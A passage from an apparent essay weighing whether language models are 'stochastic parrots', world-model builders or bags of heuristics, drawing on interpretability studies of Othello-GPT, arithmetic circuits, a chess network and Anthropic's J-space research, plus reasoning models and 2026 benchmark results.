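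The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers wanted to know whether the network's choice of the first move depended on information about the player's second move.

The researchers replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, replacing those on the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. No other square mattered nearly as much, except the landing square of the first move and the square they had altered. They also found an attention head that often carries information from the landing square of the second move to the landing square of the first. A simple probe identified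 the landing square of the second move in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves in hard positions. Jenner and colleagues don't know exactly how it does so, and they didn't test whether it compares several lines of play. The network may have learned a general way to look ahead, or it may have learned many typical sequences of moves, which would be another bag of heuristics. Jenner and colleagues also say their results don't allow immediate conclusions about LLMs.

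Even when a network looks ahead, cruder preferences can determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the same network and reports 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. The network showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too, but its late layers increasingly favoured safe play, and most of the solutions required a sacrifice. Steering the network away from its preference for safety led it to solve 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. One network can evidently contain both a calculation that finds the answer and a rule of thumb that overrides it, so a mistake doesn't show that the calculation is missing.

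### What would count against a world model?

If any sufficiently accurate set of rules counts as a world model, the defenders' position is trivially true, because every successful network would have one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the best available answer to this problem in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, where they don't treat accuracy as sufficient. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game.

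Instead, they require an intermediate state that corresponds to the world in a simple way:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In Othello, w is the game in progress and α turns it into a list of moves. The function f₁ is the network's computation up to some layer, and g is a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads the resulting activations. φ is a simple description of the game, here who owns each square. The equation requires that we get the same board whether we read it from the activations or from the game itself. Real networks meet it only approximately.

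Li and colleagues add that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Some facts, such as which capital belongs to which country, can be roughly recovered just by counting which words occur together. A probe that detects geography inside a language model may therefore partly be detecting what was already in the text. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which linear probes read the locations of places from Llama-2's activations, and they take this to go beyond statistical associations. By Li and colleagues' standard, that study is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because captures keep changing the board and make it harder to read directly from the list of moves.

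Together with the editing experiments, these conditions tell us which results would count against a world model, however well a network performs:

- Simple probes recover the supposed state no better from the activations than from the input.
- Edits to the state leave the output unchanged, or change it in ways that the state can't explain.
- The network treats different histories that lead to the same state as if they led to different ones.
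- Its rules lead directly from particular inputs to particular outputs, without a state that many rules share.

Othello-GPT trained on random games does well on all four, whether or not it uses heuristics, but the network trained on championship games does badly on the third. Arithmetic is a less clear case. Many of the neurons traced in Llama3-8B directly raise the scores of possible answers, and a representation of the answer is hardly a model of anything beyond the output. The line and dials that represent numbers in GPT-J are a better candidate for a world model, because researchers replaced them and got the predicted effect.

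The definition covers only the current state of the world, so a network can satisfy it without modeling how actions change that state. Researchers can also miss a world model by looking for a different description of the state than the one the network uses, as the switch from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" showed. A failed probe should therefore count as weak evidence until researchers have tried other natural descriptions of the same state.

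## Is there a real position between parrot and world model?

Nikankin and colleagues place the arithmetic of LLMs "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorisation. Some claims of this kind have very little content. For example, no experiment could disprove the claim that LLMs "understand to some extent". A substantive middle position has to predict something that both extremes rule out.

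At one extreme, a network relies only on surface statistics. At the other, it has a unified model, which here means that it represents the relevant state or quantities and works on them with one short procedure. A bag of heuristics like those described in Othello-GPT and Llama3-8B lies between them. The three accounts predict different results on five tests:

| Test | Surface statistics | Bag of heuristics | Unified model | Tested? |
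|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs of a familiar kind | Right where similar strings occurred in training | Right where enough rules overlap, with gaps | Right throughout | Yes |
| Changed notation | Fails if the new notation is rare in the training text | Same rules work once the network has extracted the quantities | Same procedure works once the network has extracted the quantities | Yes, in three models |
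| Changed rules | Old answers | Partly right, because some old rules still help | Right after a change to one step | Only from the models' answers |
| Editing the internal state | No state to edit | Output changes to match; removing a few neurons harms some cases and spares others | Output changes to match; removing a part harms all cases | Yes |
| Pattern of errors | Familiar answers in place of correct ones | Errors where rules are weak or conflict | Few errors, or the same slip at the same step | Yes, with mixed results |

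In practice, testing a language model on new inputs of a familiar kind hardly helps to show whether it uses a bag of heuristics or a unified model, because a sound procedure that runs on imprecise numbers would also make occasional mistakes.

Changing a problem's notation can distinguish surface statistics from a bag of heuristics or a single procedure, but it can't distinguish the last two from each other. Naganna and colleagues found the same neurons at work in equations, code and word problems, and those neurons could belong to either a bag of heuristics or a single procedure.

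Changing the rules should be more revealing. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 36 + 47 is 84 rather than 83. Someone who adds by columns has to change only one step. In a bag of heuristics, a rule that puts the result in the eighties would still help, but a rule that 6 and 7 give a last digit of 3 would mislead, so many answers should be close but wrong. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on familiar tasks and on variants with changed rules, including base-9 arithmetic. On most tasks, the models did better than chance under the changed rules but worse than under the usual ones, which is roughly what we would expect from a bag of heuristics.

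A drop in performance can have other causes, though, and we can't tell from the answers alone which step failed. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that LLMs did worse on letter puzzles with a non-standard alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes such failures to trouble with counting, not to a general inability to draw analogies.

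Editing the internal state comes closest to a test that only the middle position passes. If the network is a bag of heuristics, edits to the state should work, and switching off a few neurons should do selective damage. Researchers found both in Othello-GPT. These results still don't quite single out a bag, because damage would also be selective if the network held a separate copy of one short procedure for each part of the board. It is still unclear whether the A4 rule is one of these copies.

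### What the errors look like

A model's errors could reveal its method, just as schoolchildren's wrong answers often show which step they misunderstood. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) examines the mistakes of Llama 3 8B on addition. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and in sums of four to eight numbers about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. Separate rules for separate digits would produce this pattern if only one rule failed. But retrieving the answer to a similar problem would too. For example, a model that answered 226 − 68 with the stored answer to 326 − 68 would be off by exactly 100.

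*Tokenization counts* (2024) reports that when the answer to a sum had a different length from the numbers being added, the model always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The paper argues that this suggests some underlying algorithm, since loose matching to remembered problems should produce less regular mistakes.

In the largest of these studies, *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked seven systems, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake explained 88 per cent of Claude's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini's. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. In a close carry error, it gets the carry wrong where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10. For example, the last digits of 37 + 42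 add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway begins its answer with 8 instead of 7.

The carry errors occurred largely independently of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10. That makes 19 close pairs, and the count is the same when there is a carry from the right. A sum of two random 100-digit numbers therefore contains about 19 close carries. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of getting each one wrong (an invented rate), it would get them all right only 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 68 per cent of the time.

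These mistakes look like slips in long addition, which fits a unified procedure with an unreliable step. They also fit a collection of rules. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate each carry, and rules that estimate a column's sum would be least reliable at the border between 9 and 10. The pattern counts against surface statistics, because string frequency doesn't explain why errors would cluster at that border, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations.

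### Three levels in one model

The most detailed account of the middle comes from Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three levels by what a model connects:

| Level | What the model has learned | Main example |
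|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Features, which are directions in its activations that connect diverse manifestations of one entity or property | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Contingent factual connections between features, which the model may also update as the world changes | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled understanding | A compact circuit that captures the principle behind many facts, so that the model no longer has to memorise them | Modular addition in a small transformer |

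Below all three levels are mechanisms that involve no understanding, such as reciting memorised passages, counting n-grams and following shallow heuristics.

The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activates on descriptions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude wrote that it was the bridge. This absurd answer is good evidence that the feature affects what Claude writes about the bridge.

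For Othello, Beckmann and Queloz rely mainly on the linear probes and the edits. They also plotted the directions the probes found for the 64 squares, and the plot showed the rows and columns of the board. They didn't test whether the network uses this layout. They accept that the network may switch to simpler rules late in the game, when a shortcut is good enough, so the same network could work at different levels within one game.

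The small network that first memorised examples of modular addition and later found a general method is the example of principled understanding. In its version of the task, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 is 13. The network became almost perfect on new examples after about 10,000 passes through its training examples. Researchers found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles.

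Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding "crystallized" because it is fixed once training ends. A network that has learned a circle with 113 steps can't switch to one with 100 steps on request. So even a unified procedure can fail when the rules change, and a fair test would measure how much retraining the network needs to adapt.

Ordinary addition in LLMs has no clear place on the scale. Beckmann and Queloz cite the studies by Zhou, Kantamneni, Nikankin and their colleagues as evidence of circuits like the one for modular addition, and later as an example of many independent heuristics. This is understandable, since the waves, the dials and the heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. But it shows that researchers can't use the levels to find out whether an LLM has one procedure for addition, because they would need to know that before they could place addition on the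 scale.

### Mechanisms side by side

Beckmann and Queloz's more important claim for this dispute is that an LLM doesn't occupy a single level. They describe it as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and differ greatly in quality. Training puts little pressure on the model to keep their number down. The output combines the results of a great many mechanisms that mostly work independently.

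Othello-GPT is an example. Its representation of the board belongs to the second level, while the A4 rule and the neurons that respond to how far the game has progressed belong to the mix that computes the board and the moves. These findings are compatible because what a network represents is different from how it computes the representation.

If the mixture account is right, researchers should be able to remove some kinds of mechanism and leave others intact. Beckmann and Queloz report such an experiment by Merullo and colleagues, who estimated how much a small change to each part of a model's weights would increase its prediction errors, averaged over many texts. Changing weights that the model uses for many texts increases the average error a lot, while changing weights it uses for only a few passages hardly affects it. When Merullo and colleagues removed the weights used for only a few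 passages, the model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

This is hard to explain if reasoning is just another form of recitation. But it doesn't show that the surviving parts form a unified model, because a heuristic for results between 150 and 180 also applies to many inputs.

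Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but it competes with other parts of the model that respond to whether the content is plausible, and these can outweigh the circuit. The model therefore accepts a valid argument about apples and fruit more readily than an equally valid one that concludes that some apples are institutions. Neither extreme predicts this combination, because a model with only surface statistics would have no circuit for logical form, and plausibility would not affect a unified reasoner's judgments of validity.

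### Earlier versions of the middle view

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed that there may be several modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. They expected large statistical models to do best on problems that require vast stored knowledge, and humans to do best on problems where knowledge is limited but causal mechanisms are strong.

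Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer knew that language models can rely on shortcuts. One of their examples is BERT, an early language model that scored close to humans on a test of choosing the statement that fitted an argument. Words such as "not" gave away many of the answers, and when researchers altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did no better than guessing. But Mitchell and Krakauer also asked whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if, on a much larger scale, they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

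A year later, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, argued that critics who say LLMs only predict words overlook the complex ways in which the models represent their input. They also objected to tests of thought that a model can only pass or fail. Someone who excels at logic may be a terrible composer, and we don't conclude from a person's errors that the person can't think. Van Dijk and colleagues want researchers to treat thought as a continuum and measure it more carefully, for example by recording how confident a model was in a wrong answer, but they don't claim that LLMs think.

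Their positive proposal is pragmatic. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we can't observe a desire to catch the bus, but we attribute one because it lets us predict that the person will wave to the driver. In the same way, they argue, it can be reasonable to say that an LLM understands a request if this helps us predict what it will do, though scientists may need descriptions that fit better with other theories.

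Millière and Buckner defend a related view about originality. They accept that LLMs can recite long passages from their training text, but argue that the models can also blend patterns from that text into new output. Empiricist philosophers have long held that flexible copying of abstract patterns from experience could be the basis of intelligence.

These are mostly proposals about how to describe and test LLMs, not theories of how they work. Still, on the pragmatic view, the mechanism matters indirectly. If we say that GPT-5 understands addition, we will wrongly expect it to add 60-digit numbers as reliably as a patient person would.

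### Does every system land in the middle?

One complaint is that a scale with so many steps can fit any system, so it is no surprise that LLMs fall somewhere between a parrot and a perfect reasoner. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Melanie Mitchell and Krakauer offer no definition of understanding and no way to evaluate it.

The complaint is wrong when applied to a particular task. BERT's performance on the argument test belongs at the bottom of the scale, because it disappeared when the cues were removed. A pocket calculator belongs near the top for addition, because one short procedure covers every sum that fits on its display. The table of predictions also lists results that would move a model out of the middle. If editing Othello-GPT's internal board had left its moves unchanged, the case that its bag of heuristics computes a board would have failed.

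The complaint that the middle position is empty is largely right about LLMs as a whole. Any LLM recites some texts and calculates some answers, so "LLMs are in the middle" would be true almost regardless of what researchers found. The position is informative only when its defenders specify a model, a task and a range of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz partly do this by asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task.

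### Do larger models leave the middle behind?

Perhaps heuristics in LLMs are only a stage, like the memorised answers in the modular addition network, and larger models or longer training will replace them with proper algorithms.

But the small network had unusual advantages. It had only one task and saw the same examples thousands of times. It also made the transition only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simple solutions and gradually removes memorised answers. An LLM has to learn many tasks and has far more room to keep old mechanisms alongside new ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics for arithmetic built up gradually, and no other method had replaced them by the end of training. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may learn simple strategies early and then reinforce them too much. They leave open whether a similar penalty would help.

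Bie and colleagues found that larger models generally added better than smaller ones, but the accuracy of every system without access to code fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew longer. They think scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Their results are weaker evidence than Pythia's training history, because a model can make more mistakes on longer sums without using heuristics, as the calculation with close carries shows. The results also concern models from before 2026. The objection may be right for some tasks, particularly narrow ones that a model is trained on often. The middle position would then be false for those tasks, but any real theory could turn out to be false.

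### Is this only the skeptic's point about reliability?

Beckmann and Queloz concede much to the skeptics. People use heuristics too, but they can notice when a rule of thumb misleads them, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. Beckmann and Queloz find little such central control in LLMs. A bad mechanism can therefore determine the output even when the model also has a good one, and even broad success doesn't show which of them produced the answers. They conclude that LLMs don't deserve the same trust as minds that rely on a few unifying principles. Melanie Mitchell could agree with nearly all of this, so the middle position is hard to distinguish from moderate skepticism on reliability.

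The mixture account differs more from the strong parrot view. If an LLM had only surface statistics, a wrong answer would mean that it had no better one available. On the mixture account, the right answer may have been available inside the model but outweighed by other mechanisms, as happened in the chess network that ranked safe moves above winning sacrifices. Developers could then correct the failure by strengthening a mechanism that already exists.

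Whether a model is reliable is also a separate question from whether it uses a single procedure. A single procedure that errs 2 per cent of the time at each close carry fails on about a third of 100-digit sums, while the Othello network trained on random games is almost always right with what looks like a bag of heuristics. Discovering heuristics or a world model inside a network is therefore not enough to show whether it is reliable.

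### Trust inside and outside familiar conditions

Suppose a company has measured an LLM's accuracy on thousands of invoices. That figure is a reasonable guide to how the model will do on similar invoices, whether it uses a bag of heuristics or a unified algorithm. The figure no longer applies when the amounts become longer, the layout changes or a new tax rule comes in. A person who handled the old invoices well would probably handle the new ones too, but that inference depends on how people learn and may not hold for a model. The navigation models trained on shortest routes were nearly perfect on those routes, but lost that accuracy when a detour took them elsewhere.

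It is also hard to guess which conditions are familiar to a model. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, probably because each of its tokens holds up to three digits. It could therefore do better on a longer sum than on a slightly shorter one, which a teacher wouldn't expect from a pupil. Success on difficult mathematics also doesn't guarantee success on simple addition.

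Van Dijk and colleagues recommend asking a model the same test question several times and in different words. Users can do the same before relying on a model for a new kind of task. Inconsistent answers are a warning, but even consistent ones are only modest reassurance, because the model may be applying the same faulty rule each time.

For exact calculations, a method that doesn't share the model's weaknesses is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers far more accurately when it could write and run short programs. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result, so someone should still compare the final answer with the program's output.

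## Do the findings carry over to the models of 2026?

The heuristics traced so far come from an eight-layer network that plays Othello and from open language models that had to answer a sum in their next token. A chatbot in 2026, by contrast, may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and it can call tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Its developers have also trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs that lead to good results. Of the circuits described so far, only the two paths for addition were found in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which dates from 2024.

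Newer networks may contain different mechanisms. Even if they work much as the older ones did, the system as a whole may be able to do things that its network can't do in a single step.

### Column addition with 200 cases

Suppose someone asks a model for 4,738 + 2,965, and the model writes out the columns from right to left:

| Column | Digits | Carry from the right | Sum | Digit written | New carry |
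|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 and 5 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 3 and 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 and 9 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 and 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 7,703. In each column, the model has to work out two things from the digits a and b and the carry c:

digit written = remainder of (a + b + c) divided by 10

new carry = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0

Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so the model needs only

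10 × 10 × 2 = 200

cases. It could memorise them all or cover them with overlapping heuristics like those in Llama3-8B. Either way, it would be doing column addition, and the same 200 cases would be enough for numbers of any length. A table of all sums of two four-digit numbers would need 81 million entries.

Writing out the columns also removes the hardest part of the task. A model that gives only the answer has to anticipate every carry, and it tends to make mistakes in close cases like the tens column above, where the digits add up to 9. When the columns are written out, the model only has to read each carry from the text.

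The individual steps still have to be very reliable, because independent errors add up over a long sum. A model that gets each column right 99 per cent of the time gets a 100-column sum right only 37 per cent of the time. To get 99 per cent of these sums right, it needs 99.99 per cent accuracy on each column. Checking can make up for weaker rules. If the model with 99 per cent accuracy per column caught and corrected nine out of ten errors, it would get about 90 per cent of the sums right. Checking helps less if the model uses the same faulty rule when it checks.

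So narrow rules inside a network don't show that a system built on it lacks a general procedure. Even if the neurons used in each step form a bag of heuristics, the procedure that connects the steps is short and general.

In theoretical work cited in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers that write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than those that answer in a single step. Their result concerns what is possible with suitable weights, so it doesn't establish what any particular model has learned.

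A model that writes out its steps can still make mistakes. If it receives 738 as one token, it has to split the number into digits before it can line up the columns. If it worked with three-digit groups instead, each step would have 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 million cases. It may also skip a column or miscopy a digit, and later steps will build on the mistake. In a word problem, it may add where it should subtract. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the operation, enter the right numbers and copy the result. Correct answers from a model with a calculator are therefore almost no evidence of how the network itself adds.

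The written steps may also not produce the answer. Kempt and Lavie mention experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which a model did as well with meaningless filler tokens as with written reasoning, and failed with neither. The filler presumably helped by giving the network more positions at which to compute. Column addition needs the carries themselves, so one could test whether a model depends on the written ones by changing a carry and checking whether the next digit changes.

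### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning affects the dispute in another way. According to Kempt and Lavie, developers often begin by training a model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. They may then have people rank the model's own solutions and use the rankings to train a second model that scores further attempts. For mathematics and programming, they can also use a program that checks the answers.

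On a charitable reading, Bender's remark about chance means that truth is only a by-product of training a model to produce likely text. That no longer describes models whose developers reward them for answers that pass a check, at least on tasks where the developers can check the answers. When these models get such tasks right, it isn't by chance, because they were trained to get them right.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers gives the same reward to a general procedure and to a shortcut that works on the training problems. It could therefore replace a model's bag of heuristics, or it could add to the bag and teach the model when to use each rule.

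### Is the phrase out of date?

Kempt, an applied ethicist, and Lavie, a language technology specialist, think the parrot metaphor fitted earlier language models but no longer fits those that reason in writing. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from its own utterances, a reasoning model can try one approach, find a mistake in what it has written and try another. They conclude that imitating the process of reasoning can be a form of reasoning. They also worry that people who think of chatbots as parrots will underestimate them and be less prepared for the risks.

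They concede a lot to the critics. They describe reasoning models as brittle and lacking in common sense, don't think the models understand the words they use, and say the models still work with probabilities, as stochastic parrots do. Bender could accept much of this and keep her claims about meaning and intent.

To support Kempt and Lavie, the written steps must also contain results that the model needs later, as the carries in column addition do. Reusing output isn't enough, because an n-gram program also uses the words it has written as context for the next one. The addition example therefore supports Kempt and Lavie better than the general observation that models "think out loud" does.

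In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), a columnist argues that the phrase describes only an early stage of training. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, doesn't treat a question as something to answer. The columnist typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, and it continued with an invented story about a president who resigned. When the columnist also asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as more text to continue. Chatbots follow such requests because their developers trained them further. The columnist attributes almost all of their intelligent behaviour to this later training.

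The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 and its nonsense may be due to its size as much as to its training. The columnist admits that it is a weak predictor. A large base model would have been a better test. A system that only produces the most likely token could also write deliberately surprising text on request, which the columnist questions, because surprising text is the likely continuation of such a request.

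A reader objected that LLMs are next-token predictors at every stage, and that further training only shifts their predictions. The reader and the columnist are partly addressing different questions. A chatbot still computes a probability for every possible next token, as the reader says. After reinforcement learning, however, these probabilities also depend on which outputs earned rewards, so they are no longer estimates of how a text from the internet would continue. Neither description explains how the network computes the probabilities, which is the subject of the studies of heuristics.

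In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender (2026) replies to those who call the phrase "stochastic parrot" obsolete that people say the same about every new model. This is a good reason to be wary of such announcements, but a claim that was premature for one model can be true of a later one. If the phrase isn't a hypothesis, as she maintains, better performance can neither refute nor confirm it.

Salvaggio defended the phrase "stochastic parrot" for AI agents in February 2026 but later stopped using it for them. He explains why in *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests. After defending the metaphor to a room of people who design agents, he concluded that many people stop listening as soon as they hear it. The title of Margaret Mitchell's article, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*, also made him hesitate, and earlier criticism from Bender made him doubt that he was the right person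 to defend her work.

None of these reasons is a discovery about how agents work, and Salvaggio writes that he doesn't disagree with the phrase. He quibbles only with the claim that models operate without any reference to meaning, because media studies can define "meaning" in ways that would include what models do. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence that the critique is wrong. When he discussed it with Bender online, she suggested that the hostility to the metaphor came partly from misogyny, and he agreed. That may explain some of the hostility, but it doesn't affect whether the claims about mechanism are true.

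### New problems and new proofs

The strongest systems of 2026 can solve mathematics problems far harder than the arithmetic on which researchers found heuristics. In July 2025, the research institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best system solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

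The results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can discover the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, are harder to interpret. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores from the same day. Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The difference comes from the software around the model, so neither score measures the network alone.

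On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even when a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and that the result is new.

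If even a few of the new theorems hold up, retrieval of stored answers can't explain them, because the answers didn't exist yet. A model could still have retrieved individual steps and techniques, as mathematicians do. The FrontierMath score is slightly weaker evidence, since a model may have trained on similar problems, but it is hard to see how a model could reach that score by looking up finished answers.

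These results tell us much less about the mechanism. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1 per cent of its attempts, and a program such as Lean can recognise the correct ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

which is more than 99 per cent for 500 attempts. An unreliable set of heuristics could therefore produce correct proofs with the help of a reliable checker. The same calculation counts against the strong parrot hypothesis, however. If a model followed only surface statistics, its chance of writing a long, new and correct proof would be so tiny that even billions of attempts wouldn't help. Something in the model has to make good steps much more likely than that.

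### Unspoken steps in Claude

To learn about the mechanism, researchers have to look inside the models. The most extensive recent attempt is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), from Anthropic. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5, with further tests on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These are commercial models, though older than GPT-6 Astra.

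They looked for activations that stand for words the model is ready to use, even if it doesn't write them. A slight change to the vector h(ℓ) at layer ℓ affects the vectors at the last layer, and these determine the scores of the next token and of later ones. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(ℓ)

To read a vector, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and convert the result into token scores in the usual way. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the vector tends to make the model output, now or later. Because of the averaging, the method identifies a general tendency to use a word rather than its role in one particular text. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that they can build from a few of these word directions.

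One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

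The model seems to work out the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A skeptic can fairly say that on this prompt the model only chained two stored associations, from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The rhyming couplets are harder to describe this way. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 had "fight" in its J-space before it began the second line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "the morning light". The edit also changed "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned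 rhyme to choose an earlier word.

It also matters whether different computations can use the same representation. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" changes the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the right ones for China. Anthropic argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one answer. This is good evidence of a shared state, which we wouldn't expect if separate rules led directly from each prompt to its answer. But swaps were less reliable in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words. There, 76 of 192 worked, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

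### Automatic and flexible computation

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in these models' activations, and many tasks don't depend on it. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

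The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. The strongest version of this edit brought accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step close to zero. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before.

This fits the "motley mix" that Beckmann and Queloz describe. It also means that we can't judge the whole model by one ability. Someone who studied only how Claude continues a Spanish text might conclude that it doesn't use a general representation of Spanish, while someone who studied only how it answers the questions about authors might conclude that it does.

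The same experiment supports the point about column addition. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removing these directions hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a base model already had a J-space and used it, before the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. This makes it harder to argue, as The Argument's columnist does, that models are parrots before that training and something else after it. The training did change what the J-space contained. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a medicine without seeming to know the danger, "WARNING" appeared in the chatbot's J-space while it was still reading the message, but it appeared in the base model's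 J-space only once that model began to write a reply.

### Variables without their algorithms

At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Four of the contributors, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, write that the results point strongly away from the view of language models as stochastic parrots that only regurgitate learned associations. The results do seem to count against this crude version of the critique. But a representation of "spider" or "France" isn't yet a world model. The word directions show which concepts are active but not how they are related, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves say that a flat collection of concepts may be too poor a picture of what the model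 represents.

Anthropic was studying its own models, so independent tests are valuable. In his contribution to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also led the 2023 study of "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. On some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the evidence that the model finds the middle step first is less clear for those prompts. He remains convinced of the main result.

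Nanda also distinguishes knowing which variables a network stores from knowing the algorithm that computes them. He expects the new method to reveal the variables but little about the algorithm.

In the study's main arithmetic example, Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" in its next token, and it correctly answered 49. All three results, 21, 42 and 49, became more prominent in the J-space from about a third of the way through the network. 21 reached the top first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. Further interventions confirmed that the model used the results at these depths. So the model went through the steps of the calculation in order without writing them down.

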